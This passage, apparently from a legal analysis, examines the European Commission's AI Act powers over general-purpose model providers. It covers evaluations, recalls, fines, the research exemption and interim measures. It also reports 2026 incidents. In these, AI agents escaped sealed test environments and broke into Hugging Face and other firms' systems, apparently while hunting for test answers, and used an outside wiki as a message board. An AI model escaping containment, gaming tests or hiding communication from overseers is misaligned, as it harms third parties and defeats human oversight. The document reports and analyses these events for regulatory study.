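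The value of an evaluation depends on the access evaluators have. Article 92 mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The implementing regulation also covers access to weights, along with source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that the power was already in the Commission's draft.

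Suppose the office wants to know whether a model can help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Testers using an API see roughly what a customer sees. If the model refuses to answer, they cannot easily tell whether it lacks the capability or its safeguards are blocking the reply. With access to the weights, they can train a copy of the model not to refuse and then measure what it can do. They can also examine the model's internal computations. Access to the hosting infrastructure lets them check how well the provider protects the weights from theft.

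The implementing regulation also addresses some ways a provider could obstruct a test. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test questions. It can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the testers' activity, because a provider that could read the test questions might learn what the office suspected and adjust the model before the office had finished.

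Under the regulation, a demand for access is a formal decision with a deadline and technical conditions. EU decisions bind the companies they address, so a provider that objects has to comply or go to court. Before demanding access, the office may open a structured dialogue to ask the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, pick from a standing list or use a public procurement procedure. When it checks an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which may be realistic because organisations able to test frontier models often work under contract to developers. Christoph describes the pool of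 qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. A provider can object to an expert it considers unqualified or not independent, but the Commission decides.

### Requesting changes, restriction or recall

The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the strongest powers over a model. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider to do any of the following:

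- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
- (c) restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

Point (a) omits Article 55, which sets the extra duties for systemic-risk models. Point (c) is subject only to the condition in the opening words.

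A provider that releases a systemic-risk model without any adversarial testing breaches Article 55, but the Commission cannot use point (a) to make it do the tests. The Commission could use point (b), but only after evaluating the model and finding serious cause for concern. If it found none, the provider could still leave its own tests undone. Read literally, point (c) would let the Commission ask the provider to take the model off the market without evaluating it at all, which would make the harshest measure easier to request than a mild one.

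A provider facing withdrawal would probably argue that point (c) only lists the strongest measures available once the conditions of point (a) or (b) are met. The Commission could reply that the legislators wrote a condition into point (b) but not into point (c). The layout of the article favours the Commission, since point (c) does not refer back to the other two. Recital 164 gives some support to both sides. It describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as means of enforcing providers' obligations, which implies that there should be a breach, but it does not exclude breaches of Article 55.

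A court would probably reach a middle position by applying the principle of proportionality, which requires EU institutions to use the mildest measure that will achieve their aim. The word "necessary" in Article 93 supports the same approach. To recall a widely used model, the Commission would therefore need strong evidence of danger, most likely from an evaluation, even though point (c) does not require one. It could more easily defend restricting the model until the provider in the example had completed its tests. Point (c) is also not limited to systemic-risk models, so the Commission could in principle use it against the provider of a small model who persistently refused to publish a training summary.

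The legislators may have omitted Article 55 deliberately, because they wanted test results before letting officials tell a developer how to make its model safer. The omission may equally be a drafting mistake, since the Act was finished in haste and a request to carry out missing tests does not need that safeguard. The practical harm is limited because the Commission can fine a provider directly for breaching Article 55, which gives the provider a reason to do the tests.

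The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. By analogy, withdrawal would stop further supply of a model, while recall would also take back or disable copies that customers already have. A recall might not work once people have downloaded the weights. The Act does not define restriction. A restriction could leave a model on the market but limit who may use it, or, as Cornelißen suggests, keep certain versions or functions out of the EU.

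Unlike Articles 91 and 92, Article 93 does not expressly oblige the provider to do what the Commission asks. Article 101 in effect creates that obligation by allowing the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with a requested measure. The Act does not authorise the Commission to switch off a model directly.

### Binding commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model then offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a provider might promise to delay a model's autonomous coding features until an outside laboratory had tested them.

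Christoph compares this procedure to competition law, in which companies settle investigations by offering remedies, without a finding that they broke the law. The provider helps shape the remedy and avoids a public finding against it. The Commission gets a result sooner and need not have completed an evaluation, because the condition in point (b) applies only to measures the Commission requests. Commitments may therefore be the simplest way around the gap that Article 93 leaves for breaches of Article 55.

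A provider cannot use the procedure to settle a dispute about copyright, because the commitments must address a systemic risk. Competition law requires the Commission to publish a draft for comment, but the Act does not, so outsiders may have no chance to point out that a promise is too vague. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, other providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

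It is also unclear what happens if a provider breaks a commitment. In competition law, the Commission can fine a company for breaching a binding commitment, but Article 101 of the AI Act does not list broken commitments among its grounds for a fine. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider does not respect its commitments, but to impose a fine it would still have to establish one of the listed grounds, such as a breach of Article 55. It might instead argue that a commitment counts as a measure requested under Article 93, but a court might disagree because the provider offered the commitment and the Commission did not request it.

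### The provider's right to be heard

The Act's general rule on procedural rights gives model providers the rights that makers of ordinary goods have under Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, with the necessary changes. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the rule, which is a single sentence. Under Article 18, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to respond before deciding. If the matter is too urgent, the authority hears the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly reviews the measure. It must also state the exact grounds for a measure, inform the company without delay and tell it how to appeal. RGPD's *Article 94*, a page of an online guide to the Act, summarises these as the rights to be informed, to be heard and to challenge the decision.

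More specific rights elsewhere in the Act take precedence over Article 94, and some of them apply to fines. One gives providers at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the Commission's draft. The ten working days under Article 94 are usually two weeks, so a provider could have less time to argue against losing access to the EU market than to argue against a fine. Both periods are minimums, and the Commission can allow more.

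The provider's reply to the preliminary findings can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes of evidence. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. After the Commission sends its findings, the provider can also ask to see the file. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full versions, and they may not show them to the provider. If part of the case rests on a competitor's confidential test results, the provider may have to rely on these outside experts, rather than its own engineers, to check the results for flaws.

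### Calculating a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets one cap for every kind of offence by a model provider. The fine may not exceed 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If T is annual turnover in euros, then:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and 15,000,000

| Annual turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
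|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3 per cent |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million | 5 per cent |

The two limits on fines, 15 million euros and 3% of annual turnover, are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. Below that, the fixed sum applies, and it is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. For fines concerning AI systems, Article 99 caps fines for small firms at the lower of its two limits, but Article 101 has no such rule for models. A start-up with a turnover of 5 million euros therefore faces a maximum fine of three times its annual turnover. It should never have to pay that much, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, as well as any commitments made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

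The same cap applies whether a provider has breached its duties under Chapter V, ignored a request for information, given a misleading answer, failed to carry out a requested measure or refused access for an evaluation. Article 101 has no lower cap for ignoring information requests or refusing access, although Christoph gives one of 1 per cent of turnover or 7.5 million euros. Those figures come from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information that companies give to notified bodies and national authorities, as a chart in *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, shows. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros for refusing to let the AI Office test its model, compared with 200 million under the lower cap.

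Six hundred million euros is about 11 days' revenue for that company. It might rather pay than withdraw a model that earned much more in Europe. Other EU digital laws address this with periodic penalty payments, which mount up each day until the company complies. Article 101 mentions such payments when it explains how to set an amount, and the implementing regulation sets time limits for them, but neither empowers the Commission to impose them on model providers. The Commission could probably fine a company again if it kept refusing, but it would have to repeat the procedure each time.

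The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the offence or, for a continuing offence, from the day it ends. Each formal step in the investigation, such as an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. Suppose a provider neglects its risk assessment until March 2027. The Commission would normally have until March 2032 to fine it. If it sends an information request in January 2030, the deadline moves to January 2035. Further steps could extend the deadline again, but no later than March 2037, ten years after the offence ended, plus any time the case is in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

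A provider can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review the fine. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase it, so an appeal carries some risk for the provider. In a dispute about classification, the Court can only annul the Commission's decision.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, including how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent questions about copyright to companies that had not published their training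 summaries or had not answered informal questions.

The Commission left out some providers with which it was already in close dialogue. This probably explains why OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have received their first formal requests only in the autumn. That summer, AI agents from both companies had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

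The Commission's public tone hardened in September. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, although Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Four days later he told journalists that the Commission could evaluate models, demand mitigation and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen, who quotes AFP. Regnier described Article 93 accurately, but he did not announce that the Commission would use it against anyone.

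dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. The Commission had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The formal requests mattered because a company that omits a document from its reply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its turnover, whereas it risks little by withholding one in informal talks.

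The Commission asked more questions in November, according to a report by the news service Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That last question extends beyond the incidents to whether the companies' safeguards will work on their next models.

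On 25 November, Regnier confirmed that both companies had answered both rounds by the previous day, but he refused to disclose the number of incidents. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that covers his statement, adds that the Commission had not found either company in breach or fined it.

The Commission may next open formal proceedings. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing, so the Commission may first have to defend its right to act.

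Under the implementing regulation, opening proceedings formally starts a procedure that may end in a fine. This step does not by itself restrict anything, and the Commission can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before or after it. The Commission can also drop the case by a decision closing the proceedings. If a complaint from a company that builds on the model prompted the case, the Commission must hear that company before closing the case.

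By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not publicly restricted, withdrawn or recalled any general-purpose AI model, and had not announced any evaluation under Article 92. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since at least September, but the power to evaluate models under Article 92 belongs to the AI Office.

Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will not use its stronger powers. Christoph's closest comparison is the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. It did not fine X under that law until December 2025, when it imposed a penalty of 120 million euros. Christoph argues that platforms nevertheless took the law more seriously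 once the Commission started asking questions. If he is right, the information requests may already be changing how AI companies behave, although outsiders cannot easily measure the effect.

The comparison is less reassuring for urgent cases. A platform's weak moderation can do harm for years while legal proceedings continue, and the same delay would be harder to accept for a model that can attack computer networks. The Commission can order interim measures in such cases, but had not announced any by early December. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders, in an open letter that Uuk summarises, to ensure that the information requests lead to evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed.

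### The people who do the work

Information requests need fewer specialists than evaluations, which may be one reason the Commission has relied on requests so far. The evaluation unit has 36 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, based on a Cypriot news agency report, puts the combined staff of that unit and the office's regulation and compliance unit at 71. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units during 2027. 黃 puts the enforcement team at 38.

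The 36 staff have to cover several developers and very different dangers, from biological weapons to loss of control. A full evaluation of even one model would need people who can retrain it, examine its internals, test the security of a data centre and judge whether its answers on biology are dangerous. Outside experts can do much of this, and the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser to help with testing. But the office's own staff still have to decide what to test, supervise the experts and turn the results into a case that a court will uphold.

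The office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, before its enforcement powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Since August the office has been able to demand that access when the conditions of Article 92 are met, but it has no similar remedy for a shortage of staff. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not seem to match the scale and complexity of its tasks.

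The Digital Omnibus has since added to those tasks by putting the AI Office in charge of many AI systems as well as models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills all the posts it plans for 2027, the two units together will have about 111 people, some of whom will work on AI systems.

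## How far the Act reaches before a model is released

The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic concern models that escaped during testing. Chapter V mainly regulates models already placed on the market, so both companies can argue that the AI Office has no authority over their tests. The Commission interprets the Act more broadly, and the text contains support for both positions.

### The research exemption and the model's lifecycle

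Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI model before its developer places it on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before marketing from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. According to Recital 25, the legislators wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, but it exempts "product-oriented" research, which includes most work at commercial developers, only until release.

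Other parts of the Act imply that a provider's duties begin before release. Recital 114 calls on providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and to manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle. Recital 115 calls for the model and its hardware to be kept secure over the same period. Recital 97 exempts some internal uses, but states that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Article 52(1) can require a company to notify the Commission before training is complete.

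In its guidelines, the European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, excluding the smaller experimental runs before it. From then on, it expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, the Commission repeated that the duties run from the start of that training run until the model's retirement, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, a report for Tech Policy Press.

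EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. In a direct conflict, Article 2(8) would prevail over the recitals and the guidelines. The Commission's best argument is Article 52(1), which has the same legal rank as Article 2(8). If nothing in the Act applied before release, the duty to notify in Article 52(1) could never apply during training, and EU courts avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. But this argument proves only that the research exemption has at least one exception, not that every duty in Article 55 applies during training.

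A narrower reading would reconcile most of the text. On this reading, the Act does not regulate development, but a company that releases a systemic-risk model must be able to show on the day of release that it has already evaluated the model and dealt with its risks. The AI Office could examine the company's earlier work once the model was on the market, and a company that abandoned a model during training would have no obligations for it. On the Commission's reading, the office could intervene while the model was still in training. The two readings have the same result for a company that does its safety work and releases on schedule, but they differ if something goes wrong before release.

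### Dates in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice sets a series of deadlines over a model's lifecycle. Its safety and security chapter calls for two documents from providers of systemic-risk models. The safety framework sets out how a company assesses and reduces systemic risks, and how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The model report applies the framework to one model and includes its test results, its safeguards and the company's reasons for going ahead.

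A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days. The model report is due by release, but the signatory may send it up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay and the office considers that it is acting in good faith.

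Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 15 February 2027, its first notice under the Act, and releases the model on 15 July.

| Date | Step under the Code |
|---|---|
| 15 February | The company notifies the Commission |
| 15 March | Last day to confirm the framework |
| 22 March | Last day to send the framework to the AI Office, if the company confirmed it on 15 March |
| 15 July | Release; the model report is due |
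| 5 August | Last day for the full report, if the company may send it late |

The AI Office could have the framework almost four months before release, but that document describes the company's general methods. The report with results for the actual model may arrive on the day of release or three weeks later. Neither document triggers an approval process. The Code gives the office no period in which to object, and the company does not have to wait for a reply. If officials find the report inadequate, they have to use their ordinary enforcement powers.

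Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code carries out lighter evaluations at trigger points it has defined in its framework, such as an amount of training computation or a stage of development. It also completes a full risk assessment before release and commits to going ahead only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The developer therefore decides whether a model is too dangerous to release.

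All these deadlines are voluntary commitments. A company that has not signed the Code still has the duties in Article 55, but the Act sets no deadline for a framework or a model report. A signatory that misses a deadline does not automatically breach the Act, although it would find compliance harder to demonstrate.

### A model in training

Suppose the company in the example begins its large pre-training run on 1 March and crosses 10^25 operations on 19 April. Under the research exemption, its Article 55 duties start with the release in July. Under the statement that Soares quotes, they start on 1 March. The guidelines also support a start date of 19 April, because they impose the extra duties from the moment a model meets the condition for the upper tier. The Commission has not explained how the 1 March and 19 April dates fit together.

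The difference would matter if thieves copied the model's weights on 1 June. On the Commission's reading, the company already had to protect the model and the hardware it ran on, so the office could investigate the theft as a possible breach. The company would reply that the model was still in development, so Chapter V did not yet apply.

A company's position would be stronger if it then cancelled the release, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and the company would never have done so. The guidelines avoid this problem for notification by relying on the company's intention to market the model. A court might accept that approach for a duty that the legislators expressly applied to models still in training. It would be less likely to accept it for a fine over poor security, because Article 55 does not mention intention.

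### A model used only inside the company

In its guidelines, the European Commission counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market if a product or service for outsiders depends on that use or if the use affects people's rights in the EU.

A developer that uses an unreleased model to answer its employees' questions about holiday pay is probably outside Chapter V. If the same model sorts job applications from people in Spain, it affects their rights, and the Commission would treat the model as placed on the market. The answer is less clear if the model writes code for a chatbot that the company sells in the EU. The company could argue that the model was not essential because its engineers could have written the code themselves, while the Commission could argue that the company now depends on the model to keep the product running.

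The hardest case is a model that helps to design its successor. Article 2(8) exempts research on a model before its release, and the developer could describe this work as research. But the company is using one model as a tool to develop another, and the guidelines do not discuss this situation.

The Act's definitions also weaken the Commission's position on internal use. Making a model available means supplying it, and a company that keeps a model to itself does not supply it to anyone. For AI systems, the Act has a separate concept, "putting into service", which includes a company's own use of a system, but it has no equivalent for models.

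The Act can still cover a model before its release. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An internal coding assistant could be such a system. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in a memorandum on internal deployment that the Act can apply once a developer deploys a system, even internally. It finds support in Article 2(8), an exemption that ends when a company puts a system into service.

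Apollo Research also suggests that a foreign developer might come under the Act by giving staff in the EU the output of a system that runs abroad. This argument relies on Article 2(1)(c), which covers AI systems whose output is used in the Union, so it gives stronger support for applying the rules on systems than the duties on models in Chapter V. The Act would be even harder to apply to a Californian company whose staff use a model only in California, unless that use affected people in Europe or was essential to a product the company sold there.

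### A model given to selected partners

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. A restricted launch like this can still count as placing a model on the market. The Act's definition sets no minimum number of customers, so giving one company in Munich API access could be enough.

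A developer might rely on an exception in the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law. A manufacturer who hands over pre-production units for testing or validation does not thereby place the product on the market. Under the guidelines, "placing on the market" should be interpreted in line with the Blue Guide, so the exception could apply to a model given to outside testers to find faults. The exception fits the Mythos programme less well, because the partners were already benefiting from the model as a finished tool by using it to examine their own software.

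Whether Anthropic's duties in the EU began in April therefore depends mainly on who had access to the model and where they were. If only organisations outside the EU used it, Anthropic had not yet supplied it on the EU market. This holds even if an American partner used the model to repair a program that it also sells in France, because the partner's customers would receive the corrected program, not the model.

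*The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises an analysis by Farrell, who argued that the Act gave the AI Office a legal basis to seek some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to deploy it in the EU. That argument depends on the lifecycle reading. The office had no power to demand access until August, so the Commission had to ask for it. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share the model. Those months therefore do not show how the office would have used its power against an unwilling company.

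### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The two models were searching for the answers to a security test, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to break in. Anthropic soon reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained access to three organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

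According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times described the Hugging Face break-in as a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers went further in October and said the exemption put testing outside the Act's reach. But the harm took place outside the test environment, on another company's working systems, and the Commission has several ways to argue that the Act applies.

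Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model goes on the market, so whether OpenAI's tests were exempt depends partly on which models it tested. Faegre Drinker identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, while MLex (2026) describes the models as unreleased. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, its tests of that model were not exempt.

The unreleased model might also fall under the Act if OpenAI developed it from the same large pre-training run as a model already on the market, because the Commission treats all versions from one such run as a single model. On that view, the new version is already on the market too, even if no customer has used it. OpenAI could argue that Article 2(8) should protect work on a substantially new product, and that the Commission cannot narrow that exemption through a broad definition in non-binding guidelines.

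The Commission could also treat the tests as internal use. It told MLex that internal use "such as the testing done by OpenAI and Anthropic" might constitute placing on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This position would be easier to defend if the incidents affected the rights of people in the EU, which may partly explain why the Commission asked where the damage occurred. But if ordinary testing before release counted as an internal process essential to a product, almost all testing would qualify, and the exemption would cover very little.

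The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies. A hospital trial of diagnostic software would qualify. An agent inside Hugging Face's servers was certainly operating in the real world, but the case for denying the exemption on that basis is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI had tried to keep its models inside a sealed environment. The Commission would have to persuade a court that a failed laboratory test can turn into a real-world one.

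According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Because this theory focuses on the companies' precautions, the Commission would not have to show that an escaped model had entered the market by itself. A court would still have to accept that Article 55 applies during research, or that the companies were testing models already on the market.

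Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. He compared the problem with the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether an AI company should only have to say that it did not want an incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Article 55 is better suited to the second approach, because it requires companies to take certain steps and does not make them liable for every accident.

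The Commission has treated one earlier escape as reportable. In May 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit an incident report that the Act required. This shows how officials read the Act, but no court has examined their reading, so the question is not settled.

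Another difficulty is that the Hugging Face break-in happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to impose fines began. OpenAI already had duties under Chapter V for models on the market, but EU law does not allow an authority to impose a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place. The Commission would therefore probably need to base a fine on a breach that continued into August or began later, such as an inadequate risk assessment that OpenAI had not corrected.

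Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He wanted the Commission to explain its reading of the exemption as soon as possible, and said the Act would need updating if the exemption was too broad for the Act to cover models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argued that the Act should not leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His argument is persuasive as policy, but less useful to a court interpreting the wording of Article 2(8), under which the research itself remains exempt until release.

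### Whether the Commission can test a model before release

The EU has no general right to review models before they go on sale, although some press reports have suggested that it does. No provider has to submit a model to the AI Office for testing, and the office has no routine procedure for examining one before release.

The office may be able to test some unreleased models, though. Article 92 gives it the power to evaluate models and does not limit that power to models already on sale. Legislators removed "ex-post" from the article's title during the negotiations, which gives some support to a broader reading. But the article applies to providers and general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definitions tie both terms to the market. The office's power is therefore most secure where the company already sells an earlier version from the same training run, and weakest for an entirely new model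 still in development.

Suppose a provider has sold a model since January and plans to release a much more capable version in June. In April, the scientific panel warns the AI Office that the new version may help people carry out cyberattacks. The office could demand access and start an evaluation, relying on the Commission's view that both versions are one model. The provider could challenge that decision in court. Even if the evaluation went ahead, the provider could release the new version in June without waiting for the results, unless the Commission took a separate measure to stop it.

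The Commission has asked about conditions before release, using its power to request information. According to Constantin, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Requesting documents about a test environment falls far short of testing the model, but refusing to answer could still lead to a fine if the Commission had authority to ask.

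The Digital Omnibus may have added to the confusion by giving the AI Office a role in assessing a small group of high-risk AI systems, though not models, before they go on sale.

### Interim measures

The Commission's most direct means of stopping a release is in the implementing regulation it adopted in July 2026. Under Article 5(3), the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. It must meet three conditions:

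- the matter is urgent
- there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects
- the evidence supports a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that it points to a breach at first sight, before a full investigation

The order may include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market and that fines were its strongest power. He overlooked this provision and Article 93, under which the Commission can request a restriction, but he reasonably questioned whether a restriction would work once a model was available on the internet.

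Suppose a company plans to release a model on 15 July. On 5 July, a whistleblower sends the AI Office internal test results suggesting that the model can give practical help with making a dangerous pathogen. The documents also indicate that managers cancelled the risk assessment to meet the launch date. If the Commission considers the documents reliable, it could order the company to delay the release while officials investigate.

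An approval system would keep the model off the market until the company persuaded an authority that it was safe. Under Article 5(3), the company can release the model unless the Commission finds evidence of a breach and issues an order in time. If the whistleblower had stayed silent, or the office had taken two weeks to read the documents, the release would have gone ahead.

An approval system would also apply to every model covered by the law, including those nobody had complained about. Interim measures require a suspected infringement, so the Commission cannot use Article 5(3) simply because a model is unusually capable or because officials want more time to study it. If a model were dangerous even though its provider had complied with every duty, the Commission would have no infringement on which to base an order.

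That condition raises the dispute over the research exemption again. If Article 55 applies only from release, the company in the example has not yet breached it on 5 July, however bad its conduct. The Commission could argue that the duty to assess risks began during training, or that the evidence showed an imminent breach. Article 5(3) fits the first argument better because it requires a finding of an infringement and does not mention an imminent one. The Commission could more easily establish a breach of a duty that clearly applies before release, such as notification, but a late notice alone might not justify blocking a model.

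The words "being made available" leave open whether the Commission can use Article 5(3) to stop the first supply of a model. In EU product law, they cover every supply of a product, including later ones, so Article 5(3) would still have a purpose if the Commission could use it only to stop further supply of a model already on sale. But nothing in the provision excludes the first supply, and an order would be most useful then, before anyone has downloaded the model's weights.

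Article 5(3) also lacks some limits that the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act place on interim measures. Under those acts, the Commission takes interim measures in the context of proceedings for a breach, and the measures apply for a specified period, which the Commission can renew. The AI regulation allows an order before proceedings begin and sets no maximum duration. Proportionality would still prevent the Commission from using an interim order as a permanent ban.

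It is unclear what the Commission could do if a company ignored the order. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but it does not mention interim measures. The Commission could argue that the order counted as an Article 93 measure, or fine the company for the underlying infringement after proving it. A company confident that it had complied with Article 55 might ignore the order anyway, although defying a formal decision would damage its position with customers and in court.

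### The dispute over the legal basis

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, objected to this power when the regulation was still a draft. In its April response to the Commission's consultation, CCIA Europe (2026) argued that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance law allow such measures only against AI systems. An implementing regulation fills in the details of a law and cannot add powers the law leaves out, so the association wanted the Commission to delete Article 5(3). It also warned that an order against one model could disrupt many products built on it and might be technically unworkable for open-source models.

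The objection about powers is serious. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the AI Act. Article 92(6) lets it set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) lets it set arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither mentions an order to keep a model off the market. The regulation's recitals explain its rules on access, hearings and time limits, but not why the Commission may order interim measures.

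The Commission could argue that Article 93 already lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and that Article 5(3) only sets out how to do this in an emergency. But Article 5(3) refers to orders rather than requests.

The best reply comes from competition law. In *Camera Care* (1980), a British camera retailer asked the Commission to make a manufacturer supply it while an investigation continued. The competition regulation then in force did not mention such interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could take them because its power to end an infringement might otherwise become ineffective. The measures had to be urgent, temporary and limited to what the situation required, and companies kept their procedural rights. The Commission could argue that its powers over dangerous models would be equally ineffective if it had to finish an investigation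 before acting.

The parallel with *Camera Care* is imperfect. The regulation in that case let the Commission issue binding decisions to end an infringement, so the Court derived a power to make temporary orders from a power to make final ones. The AI Act does not clearly give the Commission power to issue final orders against models. The legislators also included interim measures in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act in 2022, but not in the AI Act's section on models two years later. A court could conclude that they omitted them on purpose.

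The association's case on the source of the power therefore looks stronger than the Commission's, though *Camera Care* gives the Commission a real chance. A court might also uphold Article 5(3) only for measures that the Commission could have requested under Article 93. The company would then risk a fine for ignoring such a measure. The Commission could use the measure against a model on the market, but its use against an unreleased model would remain open to challenge.

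CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) gave providers no right to be heard. If the Commission kept the provision, the association wanted it to add the procedural rights in Article 18(3) of the market surveillance law and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The final text contains neither change. But Article 94 of the AI Act already gives model providers the rights in Article 18, including a hearing soon after any urgent measure, so the complaint about hearings is weaker than the one about powers.

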